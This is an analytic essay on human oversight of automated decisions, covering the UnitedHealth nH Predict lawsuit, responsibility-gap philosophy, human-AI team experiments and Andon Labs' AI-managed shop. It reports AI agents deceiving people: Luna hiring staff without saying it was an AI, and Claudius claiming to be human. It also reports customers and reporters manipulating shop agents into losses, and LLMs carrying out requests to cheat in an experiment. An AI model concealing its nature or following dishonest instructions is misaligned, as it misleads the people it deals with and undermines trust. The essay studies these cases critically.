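The two sides are still exchanging evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued March 9, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents showing whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, but not the program's source code. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. These records could show how much the target mattered, which STAT's reporting leaves partly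 open. The magistrate judge cited a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth began using both together, the increase doesn't isolate the program's effect. The judge left the main dispute, whether the program makes coverage decisions, for later.

In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) sought permission to add another defense, based on the filed-rate doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts generally won't award damages that would in effect change a price a company has filed with a regulator, so the defense targets the overpayment theory. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted the request on September 1 and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming expert witnesses to October 14, according to the U.S. District Court for the District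 of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Three days after that ruling, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the central allegations and pointed out that the court hasn't certified a class. No court has found that nH Predict replaced a physician.

Since January 2024, stricter federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base these decisions on each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use a program to predict the length of a stay, but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. A physician who reads the file and then agrees with the estimate complies with this rule, but it is much harder to say whether one who skims the file does.

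### When everyone passes on a result

Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. A medical director who trusted the coordinators could say that someone who knew the patient hadn't approved more days. The executive who approved the 1% target could say it concerned averages and that he had never denied anyone care. The program's developers could say they had only supplied an estimate. Walter would have lost her coverage even if all these statements were true.

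In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we ordinarily blame people for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. When a machine learns from experience, its makers don't write the rules it ends up following and can't predict them, and its users understand even less. If it causes harm, there may be nobody who meets the conditions for blame. Matthias thought that society would have to either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

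His argument fits the number 16.6 quite well. A coordinator couldn't have explained why the program gave Walter that figure instead of 25, and no executive could have predicted it. But an executive could foresee that an average would be too short for some patients and that a target would discourage staff from giving them more time. The executive could also withdraw the target at any time, and a medical director could ignore the estimate and read the notes. Even if nobody is responsible for the estimate itself, the executive and the director can be responsible, on Matthias's own conditions, for what they did with it.

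The gap would be larger if the program were wrong in a way nobody had noticed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't afford to stay. A program that learns from past stays may count their early departures as quick recoveries. If it gave poorer patients shorter estimates for this reason, coordinators and physicians might never find out. But the company could test for this, so ignorance would excuse it only until somebody raised the possibility.

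### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, thinks that blame more often falls on the wrong person than disappears. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for something she barely controlled, which protects the system and the organization behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An early investigation stressed the operators' mistakes, although a light on their control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

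Like these operators, a NaviHealth coordinator can be blamed for decisions she doesn't control. Families screamed at Lynch over denials she had no power to issue. But Elish's operators get the blame for failing to correct a system, whereas a coordinator could get into trouble with her managers for correcting one too often. Her position is arguably worse, since she could be blamed whether or not she agreed with the estimate.

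UnitedHealth's defense also exposes the medical directors to blame, because if only they deny coverage, every wrongful denial is formally theirs. That would be unfair to a physician whose workload left no time to read the files, but less unfair to one who had the time and didn't use it. Prashant Vaishnava, a physician who used to do similar work at another company, told STAT that a reviewer answers for everything in the file, "whether it's 300 pages or whether it's two pages". The crumple zone would protect the executive, so Elish's idea is a useful warning against looking no further than the physician who signed the denial, though it doesn't settle how much blame that physician deserves.

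### Two conditions for human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for people to be in control of an automated system, which they call tracking and tracing. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) is mainly about weapons, but they count the people and organizations around a machine as part of the system, so the conditions can apply to an insurer.

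Tracking means that the system's behavior responds to the relevant human reasons. For a nursing-home stay, the main reason is whether the patient still needs daily skilled care, and the decision should be able to change if that need changes. The patients on intravenous antibiotics still needed skilled care and the coordinators had recorded it, but, according to the employees, payment stopped anyway. In those cases the process failed to track the patients' need, even though a physician and either a nurse or a therapist had taken part.

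The tracking condition is hard to apply until somebody settles whose reasons count. An executive who wanted shorter stays and got them might say that the process tracked his reasons very well. Here, Medicare's criteria and the promises in the insurance documents mostly settle that question, because an insurer may save money only on care that patients don't need. A company deciding how many sprinklers to order has no comparable rule.

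Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it has, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The coordinator may understand best what the estimate missed, and she can prevent a denial by approving more days. But only a medical director can issue a denial, so it would be odd to trace one to the coordinator alone. The medical director accepts responsibility by signing, but if he hasn't read the file, he doesn't understand what his signature will do to the patient. The executive can understand how the target affects thousands of stays without knowing anything about Walter's shoulder.

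NaviHealth could meet both conditions and keep the program. It could show the medical director the coordinator's recommendation but not the algorithm's estimate, which would also reduce the risk of automation bias. It could require him to record what had changed in the patient's condition. It could also drop the 1% target and have someone outside the coordinators' line of management check a sample of denials. At least one person would then understand the case and be accountable for the decision.

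### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers think talk of a responsibility gap gives companies an excuse. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that a gap isn't inevitable, because people decide who will answer for a technology as they develop and adopt it. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough for new technology. On this view, the people who designed and ordered the process at NaviHealth should answer for its results, including those they didn't foresee in detail.

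The reply works for the executive, who didn't need to understand the database to know what staff would have to do to meet a 1% limit. It also works in court, where the Lokken plaintiffs are suing the companies and don't have to establish which employee was most at fault. It doesn't excuse the physician, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. The executive can be fully answerable for the target, and the physician fully answerable for signing a denial he hadn't examined.

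It works less well when the design has a long history. Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare, bought a small company that already had an algorithm, renamed it NaviHealth and sold it in 2015. It had two more owners before UnitedHealth bought it. Scully told STAT that the tool he knew was valuable, that using it to deny necessary care would be foolish, and that he had "no idea what United's doing". If that is right, he brought the program to insurers but had no part in the process that worried the coordinators. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a result and it becomes difficult to find anyone responsible for all of it. The problem doesn't depend on software, though a program can add more contributors, including some who left years ago.

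The reply also does more to identify who is to blame than to get a patient an explanation. In August 2020 Dolores Millam, another Wisconsin patient, was in a nursing home with a broken leg, under doctor's orders to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict had estimated 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after that period ended. Her daughter, Holly Hennessy, made about 100 phone calls to find out why and where her mother could go. In November a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason and should pay in full. The executives could have answered for how the company used its estimates, but only someone who had considered Millam's case could have told Hennessy why a woman who couldn't stand was judged ready to leave.

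## Experiments on what a human reviewer adds

At NaviHealth a physician signed every denial, but we can't tell from the records whether patients would have fared worse without the signature. Experiments can test the effect of human review more directly by giving the same cases to a person alone, to software alone and to the two together. The tasks are usually simpler than a decision about nursing care, and many participants are recruited online. Even so, the results suggest that a second look can make decisions worse.

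### People, software and both together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They converted the results to a common unit, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On this scale, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

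The shortfall was 0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, as someone approving a loan or an order does. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pair did better by 0.19, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance.

Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. The pair beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same team of experimenters, each using an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair did better than either alone.

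Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI. Participants in the hotel experiment did little better than chance on their own, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. It is some reassurance that the 2024 analysis, for which people did this work, found a similar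 result.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Many laws and company policies that call for human review are written with this arrangement in mind. In the 2026 analysis, results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that having a reviewer redo the software's whole decision may be a poor use of their time.

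### Managers who could overrule a pricing program

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam act as managers setting prices for a firm with one rival. In every round, 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less. A third of the participants always set their own prices. Another third could hand pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and the rest could adopt the same algorithm as an adviser and change its price in any round. The algorithm had learned in simulations to charge 4 and to drop to 1 if the rival undercut it.

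Participants adopted the algorithm more often when they could overrule it. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across the games and fell as people gained experience.

Undercutting the algorithm cost a firm money. When both firms charge 4, each serves 30 customers and earns 120 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 3 serves all 60 and earns 180. In the next round the rival's algorithm charges 1, and if the first firm does the same, each earns 30 before both return to 4. Undercutting therefore earns 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4. Many participants still undercut, either by overriding their own algorithm or by setting their own prices against a rival that used one. By the fifth and last game, prices were lower in both groups that had access to the algorithm than in the group that didn't.

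Human involvement made the results worse for the firms and better for customers, because the algorithm was good at keeping prices high and people repeatedly undermined this. But the participants had no boss or pricing adviser, so the experiment can't show how often a property manager using RealPage's software would do the same.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. A reviewer may act on a wrong output, or she may miss a problem because the software did not flag it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on the first form, in which radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was normally about 80%, but it fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The radiologists were trained specialists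 and could see the mammograms themselves, so they had the competence and information that statutes require of a reviewer.

Better software can make people less careful. The same paper reports a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Checking feels like wasted effort when the software is nearly always right.

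The losses found in the 2024 meta-analysis were relative to the AI alone. Where the AI was stronger than the people, people with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.74, more than the overall average. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't support the similar inference that Wilson and colleagues draw from it, that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. People seem to lose part of a better model's advantage, but usually not all of it.

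The opposite error is to reject good advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) defines algorithm aversion as discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperforms the available people. A buyer who remembers the 1,200 sprinklers that arrived just before a watering ban might overrule the ordering software for the rest of the year. In one experiment described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, the advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm.

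The same reviewer can accept the software's mistakes and reject its sound proposals. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* discusses work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Some reviewers improve on an algorithm's recommendations. *Man and machine* reports that in the first randomized trial of a risk score for judges, the judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time and the trial found no detectable effect. But the paper also describes research in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers collected facts from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless and what the pretrial officer had recommended. A model with these facts predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions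 less accurately. The better judges were apparently using information the algorithm lacked. A company could look for the same pattern among its own reviewers before deciding whose overrides to trust.

### Six actions or one

Software can also limit which actions a reviewer may choose. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch videos of ten flights by an autonomous delivery drone. Each flight had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick an action. Some participants could choose from all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI grayed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the AI always left a correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one crash.

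Only the participants with a single action made better and faster decisions. Those with two did no better than those with six, perhaps because the AI had removed options that few people would have chosen anyway. Participants with a single action also felt less responsible for a crash, less as if they had caused it, and less informed about the situation. How responsible people felt did not differ significantly between those with two, four and six actions.

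So the restriction improved performance only when it left people a single action, which they could accept or reject, as a buyer can with a proposed order. But rejecting it wouldn't save the drone, and across all four groups people rejected every action in only about 50 of 2,800 decisions (the paper gives 44 in one place and counts that add up to 50 in another). Rejecting an order does have an effect, so a buyer may feel more responsible than these participants did.

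The study also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. For example, a physician who signs denials without reading them may feel blameless. Because the simulated AI never ruled out the correct action, the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice if it had.

### Cheating without saying so

People also take part in automated decisions by telling software what to aim for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether this makes dishonesty easier. In their first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others instructed a machine in one of three ways.

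| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating morally easier, because someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to write "report a six when the die shows two".

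The last figure probably overstates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would have looked dishonest six times out of seven. But honesty also fell by 20 points among people who had to write a rule for each false report, and random clicking can't explain that drop as easily.

The experiments compare delegating a task with doing it oneself. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, they didn't clearly ask the machine for more cheating. Human agents carried out well under half of the requests for full cheating, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%, and Llama 3.3 79%. In a version that used taxes instead of dice, the models' overall compliance fell to about 60%, still higher than people's. All four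 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction worked best against cheating, but somebody has to foresee the dishonest act to ban it.

One thing a person adds to a process is the ability to refuse. For example, a sales director might tell her staff to raise revenue by any means, and one of them might refuse to mislead customers. If software does the staff's work, the director may never learn that her instruction required lying. However, an employee who refuses could lose their job, so refusals may be rarer in a real office than in an experiment that pays a few cents.

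### The arithmetic of review

Whether human review reduces mistakes depends on how many the software makes. Suppose it makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors, or 20, and leaves 30. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, or 19. After her review, 49 decisions are wrong instead of 50.

| Wrong before review | Errors she catches | Correct decisions she overturns | Wrong after review |
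|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | About 20 | About 26 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |

She is equally good in all three rows. When the software makes 200 errors, her review reduces the total by 64, but when it makes 10, her review more than doubles the total. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns, her review helps only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With her figures, the software has to be wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases for her review to help.

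At three minutes a case, the reviewer needs 50 hours for 1,000 decisions, which would cost the company $2,000 at $40 an hour. That is about $31 for each error removed when there were 200 errors before review, and $2,000 when there were 50.

A count of errors gives them all equal weight, but they are seldom equally bad. Suppose the 50 errors are payments of false invoices at $1,000 each, and wrongly holding up a good invoice costs only $50 for a phone call. Her review then saves $20,000 and costs $950 in phone calls and $2,000 in wages, so the company gains $17,050 even though the number of errors barely changed. If the company could instead recover each false payment for $50, but each held-up invoice cost it $1,000 in lost deliveries, the same review would lose it $20,000.

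The company might do better by sending her fewer cases. If the 200 decisions the software is least certain about contain 30 of the 50 errors, she catches 12 of them and overturns three or four correct decisions. About 41 errors remain, fewer than after a full review, and she finishes in ten hours. Reviewers may prefer this as well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades.

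A company can also improve the reviewer. If there are 50 errors to catch, raising her catch rate from 40% to 60% removes ten more mistakes, and halving her mistaken overrides removes nine or ten. Asking for a reason before each override, as RealPage did, could therefore help as much as training her to spot errors, provided it doesn't also discourage correct overrides.

Her rates may change when the software does, though all of the above assumes they stay fixed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, warns that people may rely on a tool more or less as its error rate changes. If the company buys software with 50 errors instead of 200, and the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of them, 59 decisions will be wrong after her review, nine more than without it. The company would have to measure her rates again to know that it should stop paying for her review.

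### Planting known errors

A company can learn these rates by mixing cases with known answers into ordinary work. It might take 1,000 past decisions that experts have confirmed, change 100 of them to make them wrong, and ensure that none can take effect. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying staff about how often they override AI and how often they go along with it, but those counts alone can mislead. One reviewer might overturn 40 of the 100 altered decisions and 18 of the 900 sound ones. Another might overturn six altered decisions and 52 sound ones. Both overturned 58 decisions, but the second overturned about 6% of each kind, so her choices barely depended on whether the software was right.

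Reviewers with a low catch rate may be deferring to the software, or they may lack the skill or information to recognize its errors. To find out which, the company can give the same altered cases to two similar groups of reviewers and show only one group the software's output. If 80% of reviewers without the output reach the right answer and only 40% of those with it do, the output is making reviewers less accurate. The company could then ask them to write down their own answer before seeing the output. If 40% are right in both groups, the company should look at the reviewers' training and at what the files contain.

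The test needs a fair number of cases. A reviewer who catches eight of 20 planted errors has a rate of 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so her true rate might be anywhere from 19% to 61%. With 200 planted errors, the margin shrinks to about seven points. Measuring wrongful overrides requires an even larger number of sound cases, because such overrides are rare.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Everyone will notice an order for 12 million sprinklers, so catching it is little evidence that a reviewer would catch an order that is too large because of a drought. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans partly to keep screeners alert, and planted errors might do the same for a company's reviewers. But staff who learn to recognize the test cases may check those carefully and approve the rest with little scrutiny.

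### The case for letting software decide

Suppose a lender's software makes the wrong decision on 2% of applicants, and its loan officers, working alone, make the wrong decision on 10%. The lender adds human review out of respect for its customers. With the same reviewer as before, the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 rises from 20 to about 32. Some of the twelve additional mistakes are loan refusals, so the review harms some of the customers it was meant to respect.

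The experiments give this argument a good deal of support. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI alone significantly outperformed people alone in decision tasks. Involving a person also does not reliably make decisions fairer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes research in which judges' discretion increased racial disparities in pretrial detention.

Senior executives may also be overconfident in their forecasts. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) reports a survey that asked finance chiefs for ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The return fell within the range only 36% of the time. GPT-4's ranges for individual stocks were much less overconfident. The two tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the finance chiefs' overconfidence weakens the assumption that an executive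 knows when to overrule a forecast.

Software that doesn't use randomness also treats the same file the same way every time, whereas a tired loan officer may not. When the lender finds a mistake in the software, it can correct it for every future applicant and, unlike with an officer's decisions, rerun the old cases to find the people it wronged. Speed matters to applicants too, because someone whose car has broken down may need an answer today more than a second opinion next week.

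A lender that has tested its reviewers and found that they make its decisions worse can't justify keeping them on grounds of accuracy. Better procedures might let people and software together outperform either alone, as they did with the birds, but the lender has to choose among the procedures it has.

### What accuracy doesn't measure

The lender's 2% error rate comes from comparing the software's decisions with some record of the right answers. If that record contains the same false debt as an applicant's file, the software's decision to reject her counts as correct. She may be the only person who knows about the mistake, so the lender needs to let her contest the decision with somebody who can listen and change it.

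This doesn't require a person to review all 1,000 applications. If 40 people object and 15 of them are right, the error rate among those 40 cases is 37.5%, far above the 4.8% at which the reviewer starts to help. She also has information the software didn't have, because the applicants told her why they objected. But some wronged people never object, as the tiny number of appeals in the NaviHealth case suggests.

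Rare events are another problem for a test based on averages. Software that places 10,000 good orders and one order that bankrupts the company is 99.99% accurate. Past data may not include a watering ban, so testing on it won't show how the software behaves during one. Consistency makes software fair on ordinary days, but it also means the software may make the same mistake in every store at once, where 50 buyers would probably have made different ones.

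A person who reads every order isn't much protection either, because after 10,000 good ones she is unlikely to be paying attention. A spending cap, or a manager who follows the news and can halt all orders, would probably work better. In their paper on AI grading, Faas and colleagues list providing such a fallback and detecting errors among the practical reasons for human oversight. They also cite four conditions for oversight to work: the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own actions (she isn't exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job well. A performance target like NaviHealth's works against that motivation.

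Responsibility is the hardest of the three reasons to weigh against accuracy. A refused applicant may reasonably want someone to answer for the decision, even if the software was right. But in the drone experiment, people who could only approve or reject a single action felt less responsible, so a company that keeps such a reviewer to have someone who takes responsibility may get very little of it. Faas, Uth and colleagues ask whether the law should require oversight when the design undermines the overseer's responsibility and her involvement doesn't improve the result.

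A test also measures only what its designers count as success. If a company judges its pricing software by profit, it will count a manager's refusal to charge flood victims triple for bottled water as an error.

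## A shop managed by an AI agent

The reviewers in these experiments judged one case at a time, from cases that someone else had picked. A manager also has to notice when a decision is needed. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a small AI research company, opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and made Luna, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, its manager. In August the company announced that Luna had fired an employee, but the logs it published show that Andon Labs staff did much of the work that led to the dismissal.

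### What Luna runs and what Andon Labs keeps

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an AI agent, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, which includes books, candles and prints, and set the prices and opening hours. It commissioned a muralist, interviewed job applicants by phone and hired the staff. Luna can see the shop through security cameras, and customers order by talking to it on a wired telephone.

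Luna seems to make most everyday decisions on its own. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's second week, says it makes dozens a day. That week's decisions included ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, making deals with artists and changing staff schedules. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported it to the "Board", apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs who supervise it. The post is weak evidence, because it is an agent's account of its own independence, written in reply to skeptics on an internet forum. But Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes much the same division of work, in which Luna handles hiring, inventory, prices and suppliers while attendants greet customers and restock shelves. For these decisions, Andon Labs' staff are at most on the loop.

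Andon Labs keeps more control over employment. It is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out what the worker is owed, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg. Lukas Petersson, the chief executive, has said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. At the launch, the company promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

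Most of what the public knows about the shop comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". A story about an AI boss that fires people fits that message. However, Andon Labs also published logs that make the story less impressive, which counts in its favor.

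### An earlier shop in a lunchroom

Andon Labs had already helped Anthropic run a smaller experiment, Project Vend, which began in 2025. An agent called Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers at a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It lost money, partly because Anthropic's employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost.

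For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the agent a better model, software for tracking customers and stock, and a way to send payment links. They also expanded to New York and London. The Next Web reports that revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but that Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and imposters. This is plausible, since an agent that can look up what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss by mistake, but the same software doesn't help it detect a lying customer.

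Customers who treat the shop as a game make this weakness look worse than it might be elsewhere. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another vending machine, for which Andon Labs handled the hardware and software integration. It went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away everything it had. Most people who want a candle won't spend hours trying to talk the agent into giving it to them for free. But a business that handles larger sums will attract people who are more skilled at manipulation than the reporters were.

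### A thousand toilet covers

Most of Luna's mistakes at Andon Market were more ordinary. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the extra 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the storefront. The day after the opening, it lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

Luna's hiring raised a more serious problem. It offered some applicants a job after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, and it didn't always mention that it was an AI. It explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put off good candidates. One applicant learned that Luna was an AI only after she apologized for not being able to see its face.

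The shop hasn't made a profit. According to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, its balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a drop of $38,814. Petersson partly blames Luna's management and business decisions. But the rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, which is nearly the whole loss if it was paid from that balance. In April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely.

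To judge Luna as a manager, Andon Labs would need a second boutique on a similar street with the same rent, the same budget and a human in charge. New shops often lose money at first, and Luna's has the unusual advantage of free publicity. Its results so far can't show whether an experienced shopkeeper would have lost $10,000 or $60,000 in the same months.

### The dismissal, step by step

The case began with a rule that Luna had written itself. Andon Labs asked whether the shop had basic rules for employees. It didn't, so Luna immediately wrote a handbook. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human*, which quotes the logs at length, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning under the handbook, and further lateness after that could lead to shorter hours or dismissal.

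One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On a Sunday when nobody else was working, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna excused the lateness each time. When the employee wrote one morning that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" because the shop was always quiet at that hour. The employee clocked in at 11:08. The handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory, and Luna didn't look for it.

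Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and recommended a documented verbal warning. "I don't think we're at termination today", it wrote, because it had no record of any earlier formal step. It added that it was ready to go further if the staff member thought it had given a reason too little weight.

The staff member supplied one, telling Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline and that something seemed to go wrong on every one of this person's shifts. They asked Luna to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Petersson later conceded to Time that this was "a leading question" that signaled the outcome he wanted, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*. Luna reviewed the record again and recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs considered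 the recommendation and carried it out, apparently in July.

According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article by The Decoder, Luna had recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, and its final recommendation included the alternative of a last written warning followed by two weeks to improve. The summary gets the shop's opening year wrong, so its other figures may also be wrong. If it is right about the alternative, Andon Labs chose the harsher of two options.

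The Next Web writes that Luna had been issuing warnings for months, while Mint reports that it initially issued none. Both may be partly right if the company's staff gave the warnings in person and Luna had no record of them. The Next Web also names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Luna's model, but Andon Labs' own announcement names Claude Opus 4.8, and the company is more likely to know.

### Who fired the employee?

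Time broke the story under the headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). An AI incident database titled its entry *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (OECD, 2026), although the text below mentions human intervention in the final decision. Andon Labs encouraged the view that the AI had fired the employee by announcing that Luna "decided to part ways" with them. In its longer blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs acknowledged that "we had to remind her to act."

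The logs divide the work differently.

| Part of the decision | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the attendance rule | Luna, after Andon Labs asked about rules |
| Raising the employee's case | Andon Labs |
| Supplying the information about earlier talks | Andon Labs |
| Recommending dismissal | Luna |
| Approving and carrying it out | Andon Labs |

Luna first recommended a warning and objected that no earlier formal step was on record. Someone at the lab then told it that there had been earlier talks, which removed the objection, and asked a leading question. Luna changed its recommendation to dismissal. The model and the employee were the same before and after, so the lab's message accounts for the change, though the logs can't separate the effect of the new information from the effect of the leading question. A human manager might also have changed her recommendation on learning about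 the earlier talks, but she could have asked who held them and when.

Luna couldn't check any of this, which would be a problem at a company with worse intentions. A manager who wanted to get rid of someone could tell an agent that the person had received several warnings, ask whether they were a good fit, and present the answer as the software's impartial view. The agent's recommendation would add nothing to the manager's own opinion.

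Still, Luna did more than repeat what it was told, since the same pressure didn't lead every model to recommend dismissal. Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. According to TechFeed, four of them recommended dismissal every time, but GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o recommended it in only 20% of runs.

Andon Labs concludes from the replays that the most advanced models would have reached the same verdict. But if the replays kept its staff's messages, they show only how models respond after a person has raised the case and hinted at the answer. A more useful experiment would give each model the same facts with a neutral question, such as what the shop should do next. If, for example, a model recommended dismissal in 18 of 20 runs after the leading question and in 6 of 20 after the neutral one, the hint would account for most of the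 recommendations to dismiss. Andon Labs could also give the models the time records without a question, to see whether any raised the matter.

Nobody has published what Andon Labs would have done if Luna had insisted on a warning. The company might have fired the employee anyway, since Petersson thought a human manager would have done so much earlier. A later note by Luna also suggests this. When the employee left the shop unattended during a shift, Luna recorded the incident for the Board and wrote that it supported "the separation already greenlit", meaning that the Board had given permission. On this evidence, Andon Labs fired the employee after asking Luna for a recommendation and making clear which one it expected.

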